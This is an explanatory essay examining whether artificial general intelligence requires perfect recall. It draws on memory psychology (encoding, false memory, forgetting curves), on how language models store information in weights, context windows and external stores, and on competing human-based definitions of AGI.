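# Does artificial general intelligence need perfect recall?

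## What perfect recall means, and the kinds of memory involved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with the breadth and level of human intellectual ability. Memory is part of that ability, and popular accounts credit a few people with perfect recall, the ability to reproduce anything they have experienced, exactly and on demand. If some people can do that, someone who reads the definition strictly may conclude that an AGI must do it too.

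Suppose an AI system has worked in an office for a year, answering customers, chasing invoices and drafting contracts as well as a good employee would. In December its manager asks for the exact wording of an e-mail that a supplier sent in March. The system can report that the supplier wanted to delay a delivery, and what the company agreed to, but it cannot quote the e-mail. A good employee could not quote it either without opening the mailbox. Whether this failure means the system is not AGI depends partly on the definition of AGI, since definitions differ on which humans an AGI must match. It also depends on which kind of memory the manager is asking for, since psychologists distinguish several.

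### Kinds of memory

Remembering takes three steps. Noba's *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)*, an introductory textbook chapter, illustrates them with the example of meeting a woman named Lyn Goff at a party. You encode her name by taking it in and tying it to her face, store it for a week, and retrieve it when you see her again, with her face as the cue. If you can't recall her name, it is often hard to tell which step failed. Encoding is selective, because nobody takes in every sight and sound of a party, and it can also add details. People who heard the sentence "The karate champion hit the cinder block" tended to remember later that the champion broke it.

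Psychologists also sort memory by what it holds. Working memory keeps a little information in mind while a person uses it, as in multiplying 24 by 17 without paper. Episodic memory is memory for particular events, with their time and place, such as what you did the day before yesterday. Semantic memory covers facts and general knowledge no longer tied to any one occasion, such as the meaning of "parasol" or the number of bones in the body. Procedural memory is memory for skills, like riding a bicycle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, adds prospective memory, which is remembering to do a planned thing at the right moment, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. The office system's good year rests largely on semantic and procedural memory, such as knowing which customers pay late and how to lay out a contract, but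 the manager's question is about a particular event and so calls for episodic memory.

Perfect recall also concerns wording. Someone who can sing the national anthem has verbatim memory of it, or memory for its exact form. After reading a newspaper article, people usually have gist memory, which keeps the main points without the sentences. Memory researchers usually hold that readers forget the exact words of a text soon after understanding it. *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading* (Kuhbandner, 2020) found that readers retain a little more than this. In the study, 41 students read 32 pages (3,772 words) of a popular science book, believing their task was to judge how well it taught. In a surprise test, they saw two versions of each page, identical except that one unimportant word had been replaced by a synonym of the same length, and had to pick the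 version they had read. After a correction for lucky guesses, they remembered about 21% of the tested words straight after reading and about 7% a week later, which was barely above chance. On many of the trials they got right, the students believed they were guessing.

That test measured recognition, which is picking out something already encountered, whereas recall means producing it. A person who cannot list the guests at last year's wedding may well pick them out of a set of photographs. One explanation comes from models of neural networks. *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory* (2007) points out that a network needs only one bit of information, seen or not seen, to judge a pattern familiar, but must rebuild the whole pattern to recall an event. Recall is sometimes easier, though. Noba describes how some people shown the surname Shaw do not recognise it as a famous author's, yet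 supply it when given "George Bernard" and a blank. The manager in December wants verbatim recall of a single episode nine months old, which is among the hardest things to ask of human memory.

### Three claims in one phrase

Perfect recall, taken literally, combines three separate claims. Complete storage is the claim that memory keeps everything experienced. Retrieval on demand is the claim that a person can bring back whatever memory keeps, when asked. Accuracy is the claim that nothing brought back is false. (Game theorists use "perfect recall" in another, technical sense, for a player who never forgets their own earlier moves or what they knew when making them.)

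Many people hold all three claims without separating them. *What People Believe about How Memory Works* (Simons and Chabris, 2011) found that 63% of respondents in a telephone poll of the American public agreed that memory works like a video camera, recording events accurately for later inspection. The study also asked 16 experienced memory researchers, and all of them disagreed. The comparison to a video camera suggests all three properties, but each can hold without the others.

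A system can store everything and still be unable to find most of it, and human memory shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had 929 high-school students in the Toronto area listen once to a list of up to 48 words, grouped under headings such as "weapons" (bomb, cannon). Half then wrote down the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half had the headings printed on their answer sheets. When each of the 48 words had its own heading, the students given headings recalled 19.8 more words on average, a gain of 126%. Both groups had heard the words under the same conditions, so the students with blank sheets must have stored many words that they could not recall. Guessing from the headings accounts for little of the gain, since a typical word on the lists comes to mind for its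 category only about 6% of the time. Even with headings, students missed about a quarter of the longest list, and the experiment doesn't show whether they had lost those words or only needed better cues.

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, lean towards the second answer for memory in general. They see no decisive evidence that people ever permanently lose stored information, and they think the main limit on memory is retrieval. In one experiment they cite, participants learned the locations of words on a display. Over time, participants recalled fewer locations, but those they did recall were as precise as before. Noba is more cautious, saying that current methods cannot show whether traces of a forgotten school year still exist. Even if Gershman and colleagues are right, this would not be complete storage in the full sense, because their view concerns only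 what a person encoded in the first place.

A memory can also be retrievable on demand without being complete or accurate. The owner of a pocket address book with a dozen numbers can find any of them in seconds, but the book leaves out nearly everyone the owner has ever met, and a miscopied number is just as quick to find. Until he was about fifteen, the psychologist Jean Piaget could recall a clear scene of a man trying to kidnap him from his pram, down to the scratches on his nurse's face. The nurse then confessed that she had invented the story. Piaget had heard it as a child and built the picture himself.

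Someone who stored everything and could easily retrieve it might still add things that were never there. In a standard laboratory demonstration, people hear a list of words like door, glass, pane, curtain and sill, and later pick out the words they heard from a longer list. They correctly recognise the real words 72% of the time, but they also "recognise" window, which was never on the list, 84% of the time.

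A careful witness who describes the little she is sure of and answers "I don't remember" to the rest has accuracy without the other two. What counts as accurate also depends on the question. "The supplier asked for three more weeks" may correctly report what the March e-mail said, but be wrong as an answer to someone who wants its exact words.

### Where a language model can hold information

AI systems like the one in the example run on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) names three places where such a system can hold information: the model's trained weights, its context window, and an external store. The forum post *Real AGI* matches these with kinds of human memory, pairing the context window with working memory, updates to the weights with semantic memory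 and habit, and a searchable store of text with episodic memory. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vocabulary but warns against reading it as evidence that human and machine memory are equivalent. A context window, for instance, can hold a long contract word for word, which no human working memory can do.

In March the supplier's e-mail enters the context window, which is the text and other input that the model can take into account at one time. The model finds things there by a process called attention, and Gershman and colleagues explain it as a lookup with keys and values. For each token the model computes a key, which serves for finding the token, and a value, which carries its content. A book's index works like a set of keys: it leads to the right page and tells the reader nothing about the subject itself. When the model writes a reply it computes a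 query *q*, compares it with every key *k*, and takes an average of the values *v*, weighted by how well each key matches:

$$a_n = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_n / \sqrt{D})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m / \sqrt{D})}, \qquad \text{result} = \sum_n a_n v_n$$

Here *D* is the number of entries in a key, and the weights *a* add up to one. If one key matches far better than the rest, the result is close to that key's value, but if many match about equally, the result is a blend of their values.

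While the e-mail is in the window, the system has every word of it in order and nearly meets all three claims. It can copy out the sentence about the delivery. The main weakness inside the window is retrieval, since models tend to attend more to the beginning and end of a long input than to its middle, as Liang and colleagues note. Long inputs also require much more computation, because standard attention compares each token with the others and the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a longer window enlarges working memory but does not provide storage that persists between sessions. The context window alone therefore falls far short of complete storage over a year of office work.

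The weights do last. They are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. During training the model predicts the next token of a text, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a single linear layer (a stage of the network that multiplies its input by a table of weights) the outcome is a plain sum:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_n x_n^{\top} e_n$$

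*W*₀ is the table before training, *x* is the input at each step, written as a row of numbers, and *e* is the correction computed from the error. Gershman and colleagues conclude that such layers never "forget" a training input, though it may become inaccessible. This is complete storage only in a limited sense, because the model keeps the total and not the separate terms. Many different training histories would add up to the same total, so there is no general way to recover a particular document from it.

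The weights do allow quick retrieval, since a model can produce a fact held there without fetching any outside text. However, *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) observes that such facts are difficult to maintain and update. The weights also hold knowledge as probabilities rather than records, so a model with no firm evidence may still produce a fluent false answer. Psychologists call this confabulation in people, and in AI systems it is usually called hallucination. *Route to Remember* (2026), whose method trains facts about a user into a model's weights, reports that this kind of memory does well on recent material, forgets as facts age, and cannot tell when a fact was never recorded. The office system faces a more basic obstacle, because the March e-mail never reaches the weights unless somebody trains the model further on the office's correspondence. Lasting learning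 of this kind, after the initial training, is called continual learning.

The third place is an external store, such as files, notes or a database, that the system writes to and searches. In the common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds stored passages that resemble the question and puts them in the context window, where the model reads them like any other input. Of the three, the external store comes closest to complete storage, because a database can hold a year's e-mails word for word. People can also inspect, correct and delete what it holds, which Han and colleagues count among its advantages over weights.

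How complete the recall is depends on what the system saves. Many systems save summaries or extracted facts instead of the original text. A note from March that reads "supplier wants later delivery" keeps the gist but loses the wording, and that alone would explain the answer the manager got. If the full text was saved, the search still has to find it. A request for "the message where they backed out" may share almost no words with a polite e-mail about revised scheduling, and the search may return six other messages from the same supplier. Even when the search returns the right e-mail, the model can misquote it, because the model composes the reply. The system could quote the March e-mail, much as the employee could by looking it up, if it had a full copy of the mailbox, found the right message and reproduced the text accurately.

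## The argument that AGI must have perfect recall

A strict reader would count the missing e-mail against the office system, on this reasoning:

1. An AGI must have every intellectual capability that any human has.
2. Some humans have perfect recall.
3. Perfect recall is an intellectual capability.
4. Therefore an AGI must have perfect recall.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the fourth statement must also reject at least one of the first three. Whether some humans have perfect recall is a question for memory research. If none do, the argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that an AGI needs a memory as good as the best human memory.

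A critic could instead deny that recall is an intellectual capability, since a tape recorder keeps every word of a speech without being intelligent. But a pocket calculator does long division without being intelligent, and doing it in your head is still an intellectual task. People who design tests of AGI also tend to include memory in what they score. Most of the dispute is therefore about the opening premise, that an AGI must have every intellectual capability any human has.

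### Where the argument comes from

No prominent writer on AI seems to have set out this argument in full, though a few have come close. The wording of some AGI definitions also supports it, whether or not their authors intended that.

An exchange under a forum post about computer hardware comes close to this argument without making it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) asked what computer could run an AGI that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and guessed that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. A commenter, hold_my_fish, objected in *All of hold_my_fish's Comments + Replies* that Byrnes had assumed an answer to the hardest part of the question, how much capacity human-level ability needs. The same commenter later remarked that the brain's purpose is "to guide our behavior, not to remember our training data", though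 some people have extraordinarily good memories. Another commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, then brought up Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorised thousands of books, and Byrnes eventually raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes.

None of the three concludes that an AGI must match Peek. They treat him as evidence of how much one human brain can hold, which matters to Byrnes because the post uses the brain as a benchmark for hardware. Zarncke wonders whether such a memory has a drawback, since Peek seemed to draw few connections between the things he read. The exchange supports the argument only if one adds the premise that an AGI must do whatever any single human brain has done.

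*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) opens with an imaginary company that announces a human-level AI. A visitor asks the system to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The company replies that most people can't do these things either, and that many forget the name of someone they have just met or what they had for breakfast last Tuesday. Yampolskiy acknowledges in a footnote that some people could do all this and more, and that people have memorised 100,000 digits of pi with special mnemonics. The company's excuse therefore holds only if "human-level" means matching most people rather than the exceptional people in the footnote.

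Bendapudi's personal blog post *Artificial General Intelligence and Perfect Memory* uses the example of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers the exact shape of every cloud but cannot form a general idea. This example makes perfect memory look more like a handicap than a requirement.

### The wording of the definitions

The term AGI is older than the wording that invites the argument. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on military technology for systems that could do the work in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, credits Ben Goertzel with introducing the term around 2007, as a contrast to "narrow" AI that can only do something like play chess. In 2007, Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals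 in a wide range of environments", which doesn't mention humans. Gubrud's wording does, but the operations it describes need a competent person, and competent people forget things.

The wording that most plainly supports the argument comes from Wikipedia. Yampolskiy quotes its article as it stood in July 2020, which described a machine able to understand or learn "any intellectual task that a human being can". "Any" covers every task, but "a human being" is ambiguous. A human being can run a mile in under four minutes, in the sense that some runners have done it, but nobody would conclude that a robot with ordinary human fitness must run that fast. In the argument for perfect recall, the phrase means that at least one person can do the task.

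Similar wording is still in use. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* measures AGI against "the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, quote Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, as asking for "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", where "pretty much" leaves room for an exception.

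Several prominent definitions are less strict. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system could fall short of people at the remaining work and still qualify. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asks only that a system be as good as humans at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do", and Todd reports that Wikipedia now defines AGI in much the same way. If so, Wikipedia has dropped the phrase that the argument most depends on. A 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues requires the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and well-educated adults do not have perfect recall.

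Other writers use a scale, such as the six levels proposed in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* lists them as No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. As Todd explains, a Competent system performs as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a system at the top level outperforms every human. An AI that matched the best human at every task would therefore fall just below the top level, which many writers call superintelligence. IBM uses that word for systems whose capabilities "vastly exceed those of any human being across any task", and the mathematician I. J. Good described something similar in 1965, a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

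Shane Legg now uses the term AGI for two levels of capability, as he explains in *The arrival of AGI* (2025), an episode of Google DeepMind's podcast that The Decoder summarises in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. That range would presumably include exceptional memory too, so the argument for perfect recall has some force for full AGI but none for minimal AGI. Legg expects full AGI to follow minimal AGI by three to six years.

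### Three standards

These definitions differ mainly in which humans they use as the standard. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* says that most working definitions require a system to match the breadth of human performance. This requirement determines which kinds of task count, but not how well the system must do each one.

Three possible answers are easy to confuse in ordinary English, but some notation can distinguish them. Let *C*(*x*, *t*) mean that *x* can do the intellectual task *t*, let *h* be a human adult, and let *s* be the AI system. ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is at least one", and ⇒ means "if the left side is true, so is the right". When an ability comes in degrees, each degree can count as a separate task, so recalling 100 digits and recalling 10,000 can be two different tasks.

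$$\text{Typical-adult standard:}\quad \forall t\,\big[\,(\text{most } h:\ C(h,t))\;\Rightarrow\;C(s,t)\,\big]$$

$$\text{Best-human standard:}\quad \forall t\,\big[\,(\exists h:\ C(h,t))\;\Rightarrow\;C(s,t)\,\big]$$

$$\text{One-person standard:}\quad \exists h\,\forall t\,\big[\,C(h,t)\;\Rightarrow\;C(s,t)\,\big]$$

Under the typical-adult standard, the system must do every task that most adults can do. Under the best-human standard, it must do every task that at least one person can do, and the person may be different for each task. Under the one-person standard, it must do everything that one particular person can do. The formulas for the last two standards contain the same symbols, but their meanings differ greatly because "there is at least one human" appears in a different position in each.

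Suppose the world held only three people.

| Task | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a long report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recite a book after one reading | Yes | No | No |
| Prove a new theorem | No | Yes | No |
| Settle a bitter family dispute | No | No | Yes |

A system that can only summarise reports and prove theorems meets the typical-adult standard, because summarising is the only task that most of the three people can do. It also meets the one-person standard, since it can do everything Ben can. Like Ana, Ben and Chloe, it fails the best-human standard, which requires all four tasks.

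Suppose *t* is perfect recall and one person has it. The best-human standard then requires the system to have it too, so the argument succeeds. The typical-adult standard would require it only if most adults had it, but the students in Kuhbandner's study forgot nearly all of a book's exact wording within a week. Under the one-person standard, the system can match someone like Ben, who cannot recite anything, so it would be certain to need perfect recall only if every human had it. The argument therefore depends on reading a definition of AGI as setting the best-human standard.

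Taken literally, the one-person standard is too easy to meet, because a system could qualify by matching somebody with severe amnesia. A usable version would restrict the comparison to healthy, competent adults. It still would not require perfect recall, since nearly all such adults lack it.

The *Levels of AGI* scale compares a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so its standard falls between the typical adult and the best human. For memory, it is hard to say which adults those are. Median recall is very high among people who compete at memorising packs of cards, but much lower, and far from perfect, among people whose jobs involve remembering things, such as waiters and barristers.

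Each standard also depends on what aids the humans may use. A reader who commented on Todd's article objected to every definition based on human ability because an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without them, and better still with mathematical software. Aids improve recall too. If the comparison is with an employee who can open the mailbox, even the typical-adult standard requires the office system to reproduce documents word for word when it has the same access, but not to remember what somebody said in the corridor.

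### The case for the best-human standard

The main reason to set the bar high is that the largest effects people expect from AI depend on abilities that most people lack. Most adults cannot do original research in physics or run a large company. A system that matched the typical adult at every task might replace a lot of routine work, but it would not necessarily be able to discover anything. Todd points out that employers hire specialists rather than people at random, so outperforming a randomly chosen person is little evidence that an AI could do the job. He thinks an AI able to do research, including research on AI itself, could fit 100 years of scientific progress into ten. If "AGI" is meant to mark the point at which such changes begin, the level of the typical adult is too low a bar.

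Some forecasters have already adopted the higher standard under another name. Todd describes the milestones used by AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Byrnes chose von Neumann as the model for AGI for a similar reason, since the post is about how a system that can do innovative science might affect the world.

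Software also lacks the limits of a human body. Yampolskiy notes that people cannot transfer their abilities to one another, so no person combines everybody's talents. An AI could, at least in theory. Nobody expects one person to be both the best surgeon and the best translator, because learning either takes most of a career. A standard based on one person would include that limit, even though it may not apply to a machine.

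Exact memory can matter. A lawsuit over a contract may depend on whether a clause reads "and" or "or". An auditor looks for the one invoice whose total differs slightly from the ledger. A scientist who remembers an odd figure from a paper read ten years ago may see at once that a new result contradicts it. This last example supports perfect recall most strongly, because a memory can come to mind unprompted, while the scientist might never have used a search engine without first suspecting that there was something to find.

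However, these examples support a weaker requirement than perfect recall. Lawyers and auditors work from documents because memory is unreliable, and a barrister who quoted a clause from memory would still be expected to produce the page. The scientist needs to remember that a paper reported a conflicting figure, and roughly which paper it was, but can look up the exact number. The best people in all three professions manage without perfect recall. So the argument from AI's effects supports comparing a system with top specialists at the work they do, but not requiring it to match a savant at reciting telephone books, which hardly anyone is paid to do. The word "virtually" in AI Futures' milestone allows for such exceptions. To conclude that AGI needs perfect recall, a defender of a high bar has to include every task without exception, even those with little effect on the world.

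### A bar that no human clears

The most common objection to the best-human standard is that it excludes nearly everyone who has ever lived. People are the usual example of general intelligence, so a definition that rules out most of them is flawed. Strictly, the standard excludes everyone, as it excluded Ana, Ben and Chloe, because nobody is the best in the world at everything. Critics add that the standard makes the phrase "human-level" misleading. The public takes the phrase to mean ordinary human ability, and is told that AGI is a long way off because machines still fail at things that almost no human can do.

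Defenders can answer that the definition is meant for classifying machines, not people, and that machines are normally held to high standards. A calculator that made mistakes as often as people do would be useless. Defenders can also appeal to history, since much of the early writing about the dangers of AGI concerned systems that could outdo the most capable people, and readers of that literature still expect the term to refer to such systems.

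The answer about machines is sound, but it removes the reason for mentioning humans. If the standard can be one that no human meets, then "a human can do it" is no longer a good reason to include a task, and usefulness would be a better one. The problem with the appeal to history is that the word "superintelligence" has been available since the same period for systems that outdo everybody. Using "AGI" for them too leaves no word for a system that does what ordinary people do.

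Both sides claim that their use of the term "AGI" would better prepare the public. Critics of a high bar worry that people will keep hearing "this isn't AGI yet" until very powerful systems have already arrived. Todd calls it "rhetorically deflationary" to insist that AGI is already here, because people will see little change and conclude that AGI was never important. He would rather talk less about AGI and name particular abilities instead, such as automating AI research or most remote work. People could then ask whether a system without perfect recall can do AI research, without first settling whether perfect recall is part of intelligence.

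### Whether humans are general at all

Yampolskiy rejects a different part of the argument, the assumption that humans show what general intelligence is. In his definition, an agent is general "if it can learn anything another agent can learn". Humans don't meet this definition, because machines have learned to do things that people cannot, such as work out a password from the sound of typing or judge from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. He also borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a leading researcher on neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon randomly shuffled a baby's fibres, LeCun argues, the child would never learn to see as well as other people, even though the signals would carry the same information. Human vision depends on how the fibres are arranged, so the brain's ability to learn is narrower than it seems.

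Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different things, and that AGI is the same as superintelligence. A human-level AI is therefore allowed to forget a name or a breakfast, as the company in his opening story claims, but an AGI in his sense must remember it if any other agent could learn to. This requirement no longer depends on Kim Peek or anyone else having perfect recall, since a computer that stores text exactly would be enough to establish it. Yampolskiy's view thus supports something close to the argument's conclusion without the comparison to humans, though only for a kind of AGI that very few people are trying to define.

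Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, agree that humans are not general but draw a different lesson. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time but plays far worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive the tasks at which they are hopeless. They want any definition of AGI to set an achievable goal, be consistent, and let people measure progress. A definition that covers every computable task sets an unachievable goal, because a system with finite resources cannot be strong at all of them. That objection would also apply to Yampolskiy's version. A definition based on humans is inconsistent, because it calls a limited set of abilities general.

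Hassabis and Elon Musk replied in public that LeCun's side of this dispute confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a computer, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

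The reply from Hassabis and Musk gives little help to either side of the argument about recall, because it assumes as much memory as the task requires, and the dispute is over how much memory a general intelligence needs. The charge of inconsistency is also less serious than it sounds. "General" is a loose word for "as broad as an educated adult", but that definition still describes a target that people can recognise and test.

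Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" that can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. The phrase "any task humans can do" revives the argument for perfect recall, since some humans can apparently recite a book. Elsewhere the paper limits the claim to "anything important", which would exclude most feats of memory. Even under the broader wording, the system would only have to be able to acquire exact recall when a task required it, which the office system might do by starting to save every e-mail in full.

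Discussions of AI often use a single scale that runs from narrow AI through roughly human-level AGI to superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper, criticises that scale, and memory illustrates the problem well. For decades, cheap hard drives have stored text more accurately than any person, while the office system may forget what a customer told it last week, despite its year of competent work. Whether such a system counts as above or below the human level depends on which kind of remembering is being compared, since human memory does several things that a hard drive does not.

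## The argument that human memory is deduplicated and selective

Unlike a hard drive, human memory merges experiences that resemble each other. Someone asked about their journey to work on a Tuesday three months ago will probably describe what the journey is usually like. If the bus broke down on the bridge that day, they may remember that too. They will not be able to say who sat opposite them or what the driver was wearing.

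The opposing argument starts from ordinary memories like this one:

1. People keep a shared outline of similar experiences, together with some of the differences, and lose the rest.
2. People have human-level intelligence all the same.
3. Therefore a system can match human intelligence without keeping everything it experiences.

The forum commenter hold_my_fish made a similar point, remarking that the brain exists to guide behaviour. The conclusion is about what intelligence needs in general, so a particular machine might still need fuller records to make up for some other weakness. Because the first step also describes people in general, someone who prefers the best-human standard can still ask whether a few people with exceptional memories are different.

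### A year of commutes

The first step combines two ideas, deduplication and selection, which we can separate with some arithmetic. Suppose you travel to work 250 times in a year, and each journey has 100 features, such as the weather, the driver and the seat you took. Each feature takes 10 bits to record, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A complete record of the year's journeys takes 250 × 100 × 10 = 250,000 bits.

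Most journeys are nearly the same, though. Suppose only three features differ from usual each day. You could record the usual journey once, as a template of 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits, and then record only the three differences for each day. Each difference takes 7 bits to identify which of the 100 features changed (7 bits can label 128 things) and 10 bits to record its new value, so a day takes 3 × 17 = 51 bits.

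You could also keep the template and throw away every day except the ten most notable. Each of those ten days would need its 51 bits plus an 8-bit date label, since 8 bits can label up to 256 days.

| What the memory keeps | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, day by day | 250 × 100 × 10 | 250,000 |
| Template and three differences for every day | 1,000 + 250 × 51 | 13,750 |
| Template and ten notable days | 1,000 + 10 × (51 + 8) | 1,590 |

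The second row is deduplication, which stores one copy of what many items share, plus whatever differs in each item. It cuts the record to about an eighteenth of its size and loses nothing, since anyone with the template and the notes can rebuild all 250 journeys exactly. A mail server does something similar when it keeps one copy of an attachment sent to forty people, each of whom can still open the whole file. Deduplication is therefore compatible with perfect recall, but it saves space only when much of the content repeats. If all 100 features changed every day, the template and notes would take 426,000 bits, far more than the plain record.

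The third row adds selection, and only selection rules out perfect recall. The details of 240 days are gone. For any of those days, the best available answer is the template, which is right about 97 features and wrong about three, and there is no way to tell which three. The opposing argument therefore depends on selection and not just on the claim that the brain "compresses" its memories, because a compressed file can be a perfect copy.

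### What ordinary people keep

The best-known evidence comes from the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 described asking students to read a Native American story called "The War of the Ghosts" and retell it after various intervals. Their versions drifted towards what they already knew. For example, canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports that attempts to repeat the experiment failed until 1999, perhaps partly because Bartlett had not published his exact instructions. Erik Bergman and Henry Roediger then succeeded. In their data, reproduced in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026), the share of recalled points with major distortions grew with the delay. The same people retold the story each time, so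 they may have been remembering their own earlier versions as well as the original.

The word lists that lead people to "recognise" window produce a similar error within minutes, in both recall and recognition. When Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the task in 1995, students who wrote down the words they had just heard included the missing word about 40% of the time, and about 55% of the time in a second experiment with longer lists. An exact record of the list would not contain the missing word, but a record of its theme would tend to produce it, especially for longer lists, which give a stronger theme.

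People don't necessarily remember the details of things they see often. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams asked 20 American adults to draw a penny from memory, and checked the drawings for eight features, such as Lincoln's head and the date. The typical participant put only three of them in the right place. They had all handled pennies all their lives, but colour and size are enough to tell a penny from other coins, so they had probably never taken in the rest. The experiment suggests that real templates are much less detailed than the one in the commute example, which holds all 100 features of the usual journey.

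The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, testing only himself, learned rows of nonsense syllables, which have almost nothing for a template to capture. By 1880 he had measured how fast he forgot them. Murre and Dros repeated the experiment. Dros, who was 22, spent about 70 hours learning lists of 104 syllables such as "wes", "hom" and "niem", arranged in rows of 13. He went over each row until he could recite it once without error, then relearned the list between 20 minutes and 31 days later.

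Ebbinghaus's measure, savings, is the share of the original effort that a person is spared when relearning. If a row took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, the savings are 20%. Dros needed about 31 repetitions per row at first and 16 after 20 minutes, so his savings were 47%.

| Interval | Ebbinghaus | Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
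| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Both men lost most of the benefit within a day and then forgot more slowly. Dros's last figure is unusually low. He had learned all the lists for that interval near the start, when he was learning faster, and correcting for this raises the figure to about 14%. Two people in an earlier German replication still saved 26% and 20% after a month. Savings can reveal a memory too weak to recite, so these losses are stronger evidence of forgetting than a failed recitation would be.

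Meaningful material lasts longer, but people lose much of that too. In *On the Very Long-Term Retention of Knowledge Acquired Through Formal Education*, Conway, Cohen and Stanhope (1991) tested 373 former students of a cognitive psychology course. The students' memory for names and concepts declined for about three years and then levelled off. *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, reports that recognition scores for such a course fell from 80% after three months to 65% after three years, on questions where guessing would score 50%. If the students guessed whenever they did not know, they knew about 60% of the answers at three months and 30% at three years. They then kept most of that remaining knowledge for years.

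It is hard to tell from these experiments whether a missing detail has been lost or is still stored but can't be retrieved. Gershman and colleagues, who think most forgetting is a failure of retrieval, would suspect it is still stored. The distinction does not matter much for the argument about AGI, because perfect recall means producing something on demand, and a memory that no cue brings back can't be produced on demand even if it still exists.

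However, memories that people cannot consciously recall may still affect their judgements. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* found that unfamiliar objects influenced people's recognition judgements about three weeks after they had seen them, even though such objects are hard to recall consciously. A defender of perfect recall might say that human intelligence draws on a large stock of information that people cannot report. If so, an AGI might need a lot of storage, but it would not need to recite what it had stored.

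### How a brain could rebuild the predictable part

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, built a computer model that works rather like the template and its notes, with two main parts. The first represents the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. This part can memorise a pattern after a single exposure. The second represents the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and slowly learns what the world is usually like. It is a generative network, which reduces a scene to a few numbers, called latent variables, and can expand them back into a whole scene.

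Suppose someone walking in a forest sees an animal they have never seen before. In the model, the memory forms and changes in five steps:

1. The generative network reduces the scene to latent variables and produces its own version of it, which looks like a typical forest.
2. The model compares this version with the real scene, element by element. The mismatch at each point is the prediction error, which is small for the trees and large for the animal.
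3. The hippocampal network stores the general idea of the scene (in effect, "forest") and the details whose prediction error exceeds a set threshold.
4. Later, a partial cue brings back that combination. The generative network expands "forest" into a typical forest, and the model pastes the stored details of the animal over it.
5. During rest, the hippocampal network replays its memories and the generative network trains on them. Once the generative network can rebuild the event well enough alone, the brain no longer needs the hippocampal record.

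In the commute example, the notes recorded every difference from the template, but in step 3 a difference too small to cross the threshold is never stored, so selection begins at storage. Spens and Burgess tested this with computer-drawn rooms containing a coloured shape, to which they added white squares as the unexpected detail. When they raised the threshold, the model stored less and its recollections looked more like a standard room. Lowering it made recall more accurate but took more storage.

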